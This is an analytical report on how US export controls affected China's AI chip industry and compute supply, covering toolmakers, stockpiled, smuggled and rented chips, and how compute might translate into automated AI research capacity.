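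In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) reports that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July, but that developers still preferred Nvidia for their most demanding work.

The growth in China's share of the global chip industry between 2017 and 2023 doesn't settle whether the bans slowed China. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, concludes that they didn't, because the share rose by 18% over that period. But most of the period came before the October 2022 rule, and the share might have risen faster without any bans.

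### China's plans before the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the US restricted their export. A 2006 government science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 CSIS paper by Gregory Allen. China then set up a national chip fund in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025, a broad industrial plan, in 2015. The targets in these programmes give a rough idea of what Beijing hoped to achieve if foreign supplies continued.

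| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips meet 70% of domestic demand | End of 2025 | About 30% |
| Chinese companies supply 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes | Before 2025 | No comparable figure |
| China makes its own immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | First five machines delivered by July 2026 |
| China makes its own EUV machines | Before 2030 | One prototype, no reported working chips |

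China is behind this schedule, which is evidence that the controls didn't speed up its chip industry much. But the delays don't show that the controls held China back, because the plans were ambitious and China missed the 70% target even though foreign companies could still sell it most ordinary chips.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours strict controls, uses this history in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) to reject the idea that controls drove China to build its own industry. The history does show that the controls didn't start the effort, but they could still have sped it up, because a government that is already spending heavily can decide to spend more.

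The Chinese state spent heavily on chips both before and after the controls. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030. The second phase of the national fund, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first, and the third, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second. If the third phase had also been 47% larger than the one before it, it would have been about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. The controls might explain the difference, but three funds are too few to establish a trend.

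Even the second fund came after American restrictions had begun to worry Beijing. In April 2018 the US stopped American companies from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Allen finds that Chinese leaders saw this as a turning point. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain because it feared American controls, though no significant one applied to it then. More than 800 staff from YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. Comparisons of the years before and after October 2022 therefore miss part of the response to American policy.

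### Toolmakers before and after October 2022

In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls sped up China's chip industry. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied only 10–15% of the chipmaking tools sold in China, despite years of subsidies. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

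Shivakumar and colleagues add that 35% exceeds the 30% target in Made in China 2025. That comparison is misleading if they mean the roadmap's target for 20–14 nm equipment, because the 35% covers all tools. They think the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older processes.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers, whose share of their home market had barely moved a year after the October 2022 rule. Allen estimates that share at 9.6% in 2023, and the research firm Bernstein put it at 15%. One possible reason is that Chinese fabs rushed to buy foreign tools before the US banned more of them. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" these purchases. When such buying slows, Chinese toolmakers' share rises even if they sell no more than before.

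Chinese toolmakers did sell more, though. In the first half of 2025, revenue rose 30% at Naura, the country's largest, and 44% at its smaller rival AMEC. It is harder to tell whether they grew faster than they would have without the controls. Allen found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 onwards, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 controls had caused the boom, that growth should have sped up.

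Allen suggests that Beijing and its toolmakers were already investing about as fast as they could use the money, while the new rules cut them off from American components and experts. But the figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish their spending, and end in 2024, before most of the increase in market share.

Some Chinese fabs replaced American tools with other foreign ones. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, found that exports of chipmaking tools from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after unilateral American measures. American companies may have made some of these tools, since Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers increasingly supplied China from factories abroad. Their sales in China were 1.6 times the value of chipmaking tools exported there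 from the United States in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024.

A Chinese fab that can buy the same machine from a factory in Singapore has little reason to try Naura's. When several countries adopt controls together, the fab has fewer foreign suppliers to turn to. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Fan, Handley and Limão in which coordinated controls cut the target's imports substantially more than American controls alone. Coordination should therefore hurt Chinese fabs more, but also bring Chinese toolmakers more customers.

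### Reluctant buyers and official orders

The clearest evidence for acceleration is a change among buyers who had avoided Chinese suppliers. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". This changed with the 2023 restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), which carries the Reuters story. The change helps Chinese toolmakers because they need a working fab to find and fix faults in their machines.

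Naura also began making electrostatic chucks, the parts that hold a wafer in place, for machines from the American company Lam Research. The fabs needed them to replace worn parts because Lam could no longer service the machines after the 2023 restrictions. In this case the controls created demand for a Chinese product that hardly anyone would otherwise have wanted.

Beijing has since added its own restrictions on foreign technology. Three people told Reuters that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. The government hasn't published this rule and makes exceptions for advanced production lines. In 2024, Beijing also reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

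The 50% rule has the most effect on older production lines, where American, Japanese and European tools are often still legal to buy. Chinese toolmakers' gains there come directly from Beijing's rule and only indirectly from American controls. Beijing might have issued the rule without the controls, but it had already spent decades pressing companies to buy Chinese, with disappointing results. By making foreign supply unreliable, the US gave those companies a reason of their own to comply.

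Buying worse equipment and chips slows down Chinese AI now, whatever effect it has on the chip industry later. In a 2026 commentary, the Asia Society argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies onto inferior products during a critical period for AI. It cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. The AI company Zhipu had to cut daily new sign-ups for a coding product to 20% of their previous level because it lacked computing capacity.

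China's chip industry would also have advanced under free trade. Foreign toolmakers used to train staff at Chinese fabs to get the most out of their machines, and sometimes helped the fabs develop advanced processes. Allen compares this with Tesla, whose Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts from local suppliers that also serve its Chinese competitors. China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without American controls to push it. FDD goes further, predicting that lifting the chip controls would speed up substitution because Chinese companies could study and copy what they bought, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

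### Two studies with comparison groups

Economists have studied the effects of earlier controls more rigorously. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. BIS had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only products in the dropped ones.

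The first group's imports of controlled goods from the US fell by about 90%, and its total imports of those goods fell by 55%. Its research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41%, relative to the other group. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

This is good evidence that losing imports can make Chinese companies do more research, but weaker evidence about the current controls. A patent application doesn't show that a product works as well as the one it replaces, and BIS didn't choose the 18 dropped products at random. The 2022 rule also stopped American engineers from helping Chinese toolmakers, which the 2007 rule didn't do.

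Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared Chinese companies on the US Entity List with similar unlisted ones. Over five years, listing reduced revenue by an average of 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Revenue fell fastest among electronics and computer companies.

Of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, only 149 companies had enough data for the study. It excludes companies that closed soon after being added to the list, which would make the true damage larger. On the other hand, Albertson and colleagues could not see whether owners had moved business into new companies. If customers switch to a Chinese supplier that isn't on the list, the listed company shrinks but the industry may not. Huawei is on the list, and its AI chip business has grown rapidly.

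Both studies can be right, since a company can shrink while spending more on research. Neither measures how advanced the industry as a whole became.

### Stock market listings and share prices

In September 2026, news reports said that export controls had helped China remove weak points in its supply chain. The reports were based on a Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* summarizes the results, citing the South China Morning Post. The bank identified which companies worked on "chokepoints", technologies for which China depends on other countries. These companies made up under one in ten listings in 2022 and about one in five in 2026. Of the 21 in 2026, 19 were closely tied to semiconductors.

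This method counts companies selling shares rather than weak points that China has removed. It also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the controls from those of the AI boom or Beijing's own policy. An expert quoted in Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) linked the listings to the growth of future industries and the push for self-reliance.

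A stock market listing can be a sign of trouble. *Survival, not scale* (Xie, 2025) found that Chinese AI chip start-ups were hurrying to go public because private funding was becoming scarce and the controls were limiting their access to tools and foundries.

Investors expect Chinese suppliers to benefit from the latest restrictions. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in several suppliers of chip packaging, lithography equipment and Huawei components rose by 20% on 30 November, their exchange's daily limit. The remote-access rule had been public for two weeks by then. A fund manager quoted in the article also cited expectations that Huawei's monthly output of its newest chips would rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000.

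Share prices reflect expected profits, and a protected company can earn more without making better products. A report from the brokerage Orient Securities, also described by Yicai Global, is more useful. It says that leading Chinese AI developers plan to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster because of the rule. This supports the claim that controls speed up adoption of Chinese chips, though the developers have only announced their plans.

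### Etching, deposition and lithography

The US and its allies restrict several kinds of chipmaking tools, but China has advanced much further in some than in others. By 2025, Chinese companies supplied 40% of the domestic market for etching and deposition equipment. Analysts estimate that they supplied about half of the market for machines that clean wafers and strip off the light-sensitive coating. By the end of that year, Naura was testing its etching tools on SMIC's 7 nm line, soon after introducing them at 14 nm.

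Lithography is far behind. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, but these were worth only 850 million yuan, or about $120 million. The average order was about $290,000, so most were probably for parts or simple machines.

Bernstein's analysis, which Allen cites, found that market conditions and technical difficulty best predicted how far China had come in each segment. Lithography has lagged even though the Dutch ban on EUV sales is among the oldest and strictest controls, which suggests that controls were not the main cause of progress. Controls can create a customer for a Chinese etching machine that nearly works, but they can't do much for a lithography machine that is ten years from working.

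The EUV ban may have helped Chinese etching companies in another way, because SMIC's multi-patterning requires additional etching and deposition steps. The ban therefore increases demand for the tools that Chinese companies are best at making.

Controls on chips and on tools also affect the industry differently. When the US bans Nvidia's chips, Huawei gains customers and its factories keep their machines. A ban on tools can speed up Chinese toolmaking while slowing Chinese chipmaking, because Naura gains customers but SMIC loses machines it needs to make Huawei's chips. However, the 2022 rule also cut off American components that Naura used in its own products.

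### Direction and size of the effect

The controls have probably made China's chip industry more independent. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen by 20 to 25 percentage points since before the controls. That is close to an upper limit on the controls' effect so far, because some of the increase would have happened anyway and some may reflect falling imports or different ways of measuring the market. Chinese etching companies have probably also become more capable, since they can now test their machines in SMIC's fabs.

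The controls have probably slowed China's progress in advanced chips so far. Without them, SMIC could have bought EUV machines since 2019 and would almost certainly have better processes, and Huawei could have kept using TSMC. The extra customers that the controls bring to Chinese chipmakers do little to offset this for now, because Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand. Wessner, who co-wrote the CSIS paper on acceleration, accepts in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China's progress but argues that they can't secure lasting American leadership.

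The long-term effect could still be positive for China. In the earlier illustrative model, chip controls did more harm than good on long timelines only if they eventually added about 4.7 percentage points to China's share of the world's compute. None of these studies measures compute, so we can't tell from them whether the effect will be that large. An effect that large would require Chinese tools good enough to expand advanced chip production, and AI Futures Project doesn't expect large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines until 2032 at the earliest. If the controls backfire this way, most of the harm will probably come after the early 2030s.

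## Stockpiled, smuggled and rented compute

Huawei makes only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia, yet Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to their American rivals. One reason is that they also use chips and parts bought before a control took effect, smuggled in afterwards or rented abroad. These sources matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. A two-year reserve would last the whole time if it arrives in two years, but only a fifth of the time if it arrives in ten.

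A reserve of components eventually runs out. Finished chips keep working, but their owner falls behind as rivals buy more and better ones. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. A developer with a fixed stock of chips therefore gets about 2.8 times as much effective compute from them each year. If its rivals make the same gains and also triple their compute each year, their effective compute grows about 8.5-fold annually. By the formula used earlier for Anthropic's hoped-for lead, the developer falls about six months further behind each year, which puts it a year behind after two years and three years behind after six.

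### Chips bought before the rules changed

When BIS announced in October 2023 that it would restrict the A800 and H800, Chinese companies rushed to buy more before the rule took effect, DIGITIMES reported at the time. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that China obtained about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year or so that Nvidia could sell them, together equivalent to about 155,000 H100s. Harithas counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, and his figures for the H20 and the Ascend were also higher than ChinaTalk's, so he probably overestimated China's stock.

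Tencent has said the most about its chip stockpile. Its president, Martin Lau, said in November 2023 that Tencent had been the first to order the H800 and had enough for "at least another couple of generations" of its Hunyuan model, according to Bloomberg. The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that Lau also expected the new rule to affect Tencent's cloud services eventually. In May 2025, a month after the US restricted the H20, Tencent still had enough chips to train "a few more generations", according to Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*.

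By November 2025, Tencent had enough chips for its own use but too few to rent out as many as cloud customers wanted, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. A year later, Lau said the next version of Hunyuan would take longer to train. Tencent's reserve therefore lasted about two years before customers felt the shortage, and about three before the company expected slower training. The H800s would have run short sooner if Tencent had not also been able to buy H20s until April 2025 and rent chips abroad.

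### Huawei's foreign dies and memory

Huawei's most valuable reserve was a stock of logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained in violation of export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that the analyst Lennart Heim also estimated about 3 million, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each. Those 910Cs would provide as much compute as about 1.1 million H100s, more than twice that of all the AI chips China had legally bought abroad.

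According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would need another 860,000 dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied almost every Ascend of this generation that Huawei sold from 2024 to 2026. It is hard to say exactly when the reserve ran out, because SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used and some of TSMC's will have been ruined in packaging. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the reserve to last at most nine more months.

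China stockpiled memory even faster. BIS announced its control on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained in total. At eight stacks per 910C, that was enough for 875,000 chips, or about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Buyers had plenty of warning, because news reports had described the coming rule for months. BIS gave much less notice of its remote-access rule in November 2026, which took effect three days after it was filed, apart from the grace period for existing data centres.

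Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI found that Huawei was still using stockpiled or smuggled HBM in 2026.

Chipmaking tools are a longer-lasting reserve, as long as fabs can get parts and servicing. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to put it on the Entity List, which didn't happen. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on tools that year, up from almost nothing in 2022. Gaps between countries' rules helped both companies. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt an American control about six months late, or never, and Chinese fabs can place rush orders with Japanese and Dutch toolmakers in the meantime. These machines could still be making chips in the early 2030s, so a reserve of tools helps China on medium timelines as well as short ones. SMIC has had time since April 2026 to prepare for the MATCH Act, which would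 cut off its supply of immersion lithography machines.

| Reserve | Size | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A800s and H800s | About 237,000 chips | Two to three years at Tencent, with help from other chips |
| H20s | About 1.5 million chips | Still in use, mainly for inference |
| Ascend dies from TSMC | More than 2.9 million | Two years or a little more |
| HBM | 13 million stacks | One to two years after the control |
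| Chipmaking tools | No reliable count | Still in use, probably for years |

### ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published the most complete public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies can use. It added up legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and rented chips, all converted to H100-equivalents. Company filings and Epoch AI's data gave fairly good figures for the first two. For smuggled and rented chips, the analyst Aqib Zakaria gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range, drew random values from those ranges many thousands of times and took the median result.

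| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Accessed remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Huawei sold about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third row, and nine smaller companies sold the rest. But the row counts chips by seller, so it includes Ascends with TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory. If TSMC made all of Huawei's dies, excluding Huawei's chips leaves only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and some of the smaller companies also had chips made abroad. China could therefore have produced well under 904,000 H100-equivalents without foreign factories.

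The next day, ChinaTalk published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, based on how much compute Chinese AI services need. He estimated that running models would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents constantly busy. Since inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, this requires about 431,000 of them. Another 128,000 for training brings the minimum to about 558,000. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, being installed or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

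The match is weaker support than it looks. The estimate falls to 1.9 million with 30% in use and rises to 5.6 million with 10%. Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice, with the 55% and again with the 20%. Spread over a year, his figure for training comes to about 34,000 H100-equivalents of continuous work. Adding this to the 237,000 and dividing only once, by 20%, gives about 1.4 million, below Zakaria's whole range.

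Other counts support Zakaria's estimate better. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and offshore chips. Zakaria's figure for the same categories a few months later is 1.36 million. The two share some data, so they aren't fully independent. ChinaTalk's later article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the total at 2.5 to 2.8 million and warns that a single number hides large differences in quality.

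### How many chips were smuggled

CNAS (2023) guessed in October that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year (with a range of 1% to 40%) and 6% of the inference compute.

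ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The US indictment in the Supermicro case alone had raised its median estimate by 30%, from 240,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000. Epoch AI's median is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

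Amodei argued in January 2025 that China couldn't smuggle in millions of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips over two years is consistent with that, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million. But 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If Harithas is right that China needs only one well-equipped laboratory, smuggling alone could have supplied it. In practice, though, the chips went to many buyers, and Nvidia won't repair them.

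Spending on enforcement was small compared with the smuggling trade. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS spent about $55 million a year enforcing all its export controls.

### Renting before the November rule

Renting was the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources and the hardest to measure, because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals and the upper one from all the compute available to rent worldwide. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese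 companies, a little less than ChinaTalk's 36%.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data between countries, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and distance from China has little effect on those links. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models on a cloud in the United States. Serving Chinese users from abroad is harder, because Beijing doesn't let companies send large amounts of data out of the country. Renting therefore helped most with training, for which Chinese chips are least suitable.

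Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the compute Chinese companies could access in overseas data centres would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The later figure is as much as ChinaTalk estimated they had from all sources in April 2026. The projected increase of 1.8 million is about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If the rule works, most of its effect will come from preventing this growth.

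Chinese companies may still be able to rent compute directly from American data centres, since the rule, as Kok and colleagues describe it, applies to data centres outside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage them to do so. The US government could monitor these customers more easily and cut them off faster, but they could keep training models until it did.

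### After the November rule

Tencent and Alibaba reported their quarterly results within days of the rule's release. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that both expected domestic chips to protect their cloud businesses but not to prevent delays to new models. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no impact on its cloud business, because it mostly runs models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Lau said of training that "it sets everyone back in China."

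Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thought the company's cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45% next year and return to at least 50% by 2028. He said its own T-Head chips could already train very large models, but their production would not increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Alibaba had announced massive data-centre investments in September, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), but Wu now said it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts.

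Wu wanted to reassure investors, so his dates may be optimistic. Even on those dates, the disruption would last one to two years. That is most of the time left before transformative AI if Amodei's forecast is right, but only a small part of it if transformative AI arrives in 2040.

Smaller companies expect to suffer more. Moonshot thinks losing its overseas compute could double the time between its major releases. It has no large data centres of its own and may have to rent from its competitors. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and the new rule could delay it until at least early 2027. But The Business Times reports that the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. With the rule and the barriers to distillation both affecting Chinese companies, it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown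 in their models comes from export controls.

Suppliers and lenders reacted before BIS had enforced anything. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, and at least two companies that build Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Data centres in the region began looking for American customers instead. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in about a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, which suggests some of the compute Chinese companies gave up will go to their rivals at a slightly lower price.

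AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of that budget. This is the guaranteed demand for Chinese chips that critics of the controls warn about, and Lau himself expects the controls to speed up China's chip industry.

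For now, though, there are few Chinese chips to buy. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest models. TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers since the rule came out, so those designers must compete for space at SMIC. Three people told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would probably slow. The companies would have little reason to cut back if they could easily replace their rented Nvidia chips.

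### How well the earlier controls had worked

By April 2026, the controls had made it much harder for Chinese companies to own the best chips than to use them. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips made up 52% of the compute available to Chinese companies that month. If TSMC made all of Huawei's dies, the total share that got around the controls rises to 77%.

The controls still kept China short of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, from May 2026, reports that shortages were holding back Chinese developers, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Lack of money doesn't explain the shortages at the largest companies. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $12.2 billion, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Without controls, it would presumably have bought many more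 Nvidia chips. The controls therefore seem to have limited China's total compute while leaving it enough to train competitive models.

The strong Chinese models of 2023 to 2026 are poor evidence that strict controls can't work, because Chinese developers had stockpiled chips and could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. But the US took four years to restrict large-scale renting, and a government that closes each gap several years late will get much less from its controls if transformative AI is close.

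Stockpiles and leaks also change the usual claim about timelines. A chip control has little effect while buyers can draw on stockpiles. Its effect grows as those stockpiles age and the government closes loopholes, then shrinks once China can make good substitutes. If transformative AI had arrived in 2025, the controls would have done much less than their supporters hoped. They may only now be entering their most effective period, because Huawei is running out of foreign-made dies and memory while the US is restricting compute rental.

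Beijing can still reduce the impact by letting the H200s held in Hong Kong into mainland China. These chips would replace more than half of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies were using remotely, but they would also take customers from Huawei while American policy is pushing customers toward it.

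## Whether total inference compute decides the outcome once AI does AI research

When AI systems can do AI research themselves, the number of researchers a country has will depend on its chips:

AI researchers = total compute × share used to run them ÷ compute each one needs

Wildeford applied similar reasoning to AI workers in general. The reasoning matters more for research, because AIs that do AI research can improve the next generation of models, including by making them cheaper to run.

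A training run needs thousands of closely linked chips, so a country's largest cluster limits how big a model it can train. Copies of a finished model can work separately, each on a small group of chips, in different data centres and on hardware of different ages. If the number of AI systems doing research determines who leads, total compute matters more than the largest cluster, and Harithas is wrong that one well-equipped laboratory would be enough for China.

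### Two countries at ten to one

As an illustration, suppose one country has 10 million H100-equivalents and another has 1 million. Both use 6% of their compute to run AI researchers, and each researcher running on the better model needs one H100-equivalent.

| | Larger country | Smaller country, equal model | Smaller country, model half as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total H100-equivalents | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |
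| H100-equivalents running AI researchers | 600,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| H100-equivalents per researcher | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI researchers | 600,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

If the two countries have equal models, the larger one has ten times as many AI researchers. If the smaller country's model needs twice as much compute for the same work, the larger country has twenty times as many. The smaller country could match the larger one by using 60% of its own compute to run researchers if its model were equal, but with the less efficient model it would need 120%, which is more than it has.

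The less efficient case is realistic. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot priced it well below competing American models. But a low price per token doesn't help much if a model needs many more tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that on a test of office work the model cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

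Nobody knows how much compute an AI researcher will need. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for GPT-5 to generate around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, while GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million to do a day's worth of programming tasks. Combining these two measures of a day's work gives about 7 million "digital workers", or 15 per H100-equivalent, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million workers. This uncertainty matters much less for the ratio of two countries' digital workers, because it affects both counts.

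### How a laboratory might divide its compute

The 6% comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Dean guessed how the leading American company would use its compute:

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
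| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

In this forecast, the company has 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. Dean rounds 6% of that to 1 million, which run 600,000 copies of the model at 430 tokens a second each.

The company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast setting produces only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, so running copies fast would be especially hard for a country short of compute.

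Dean calls the split exploratory, and his estimate that serving customers would take 30% of the leading company's compute in 2025 already looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute that year roughly evenly between research and development and inference for its products. If serving customers keeps taking half, the company will have much less left for automated research than Dean expected.

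### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that groups of agents tried different approaches and OpenAI passed the most useful ideas between them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

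The agents' work took surprisingly little compute. They averaged about 35 billion tokens a day, which would need about 900 H100-equivalents at the rate Epoch AI calculated for GPT-5. OpenAI's new model probably uses more compute per token, and the agents also used compute to read one another's messages. But even ten times as much compute would be about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

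The reported cost is also modest. OpenAI executives quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put it in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

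A Chinese laboratory could spare 9,000 H100-equivalents, but it would also have needed a model as good as OpenAI's. For a single project of this size, the model matters more than total compute, which determines how many such projects a country can run at once. If Chinese developers had the same model and gave it 6% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted, they could run about 19 of these projects together, even at the higher figure of 9,000 H100-equivalents each.

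### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Ten times as many researchers won't make ten times as many discoveries if they often try the same ideas or have to wait for one another. A simple model of this raises the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce 3.2 times as much research. With a power of 0.3, they produce twice as much, and twenty times as many researchers produce 2.5 times as much.

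Some weak evidence suggests a low figure. Tunguz, an investor, reports from OpenAI's data that a 40-fold rise in spending on compute yielded three times as many hours of work, which corresponds to a power of about 0.3. But this measures hours of work rather than discoveries, and OpenAI's staff were still learning to use agents while the spending rose.

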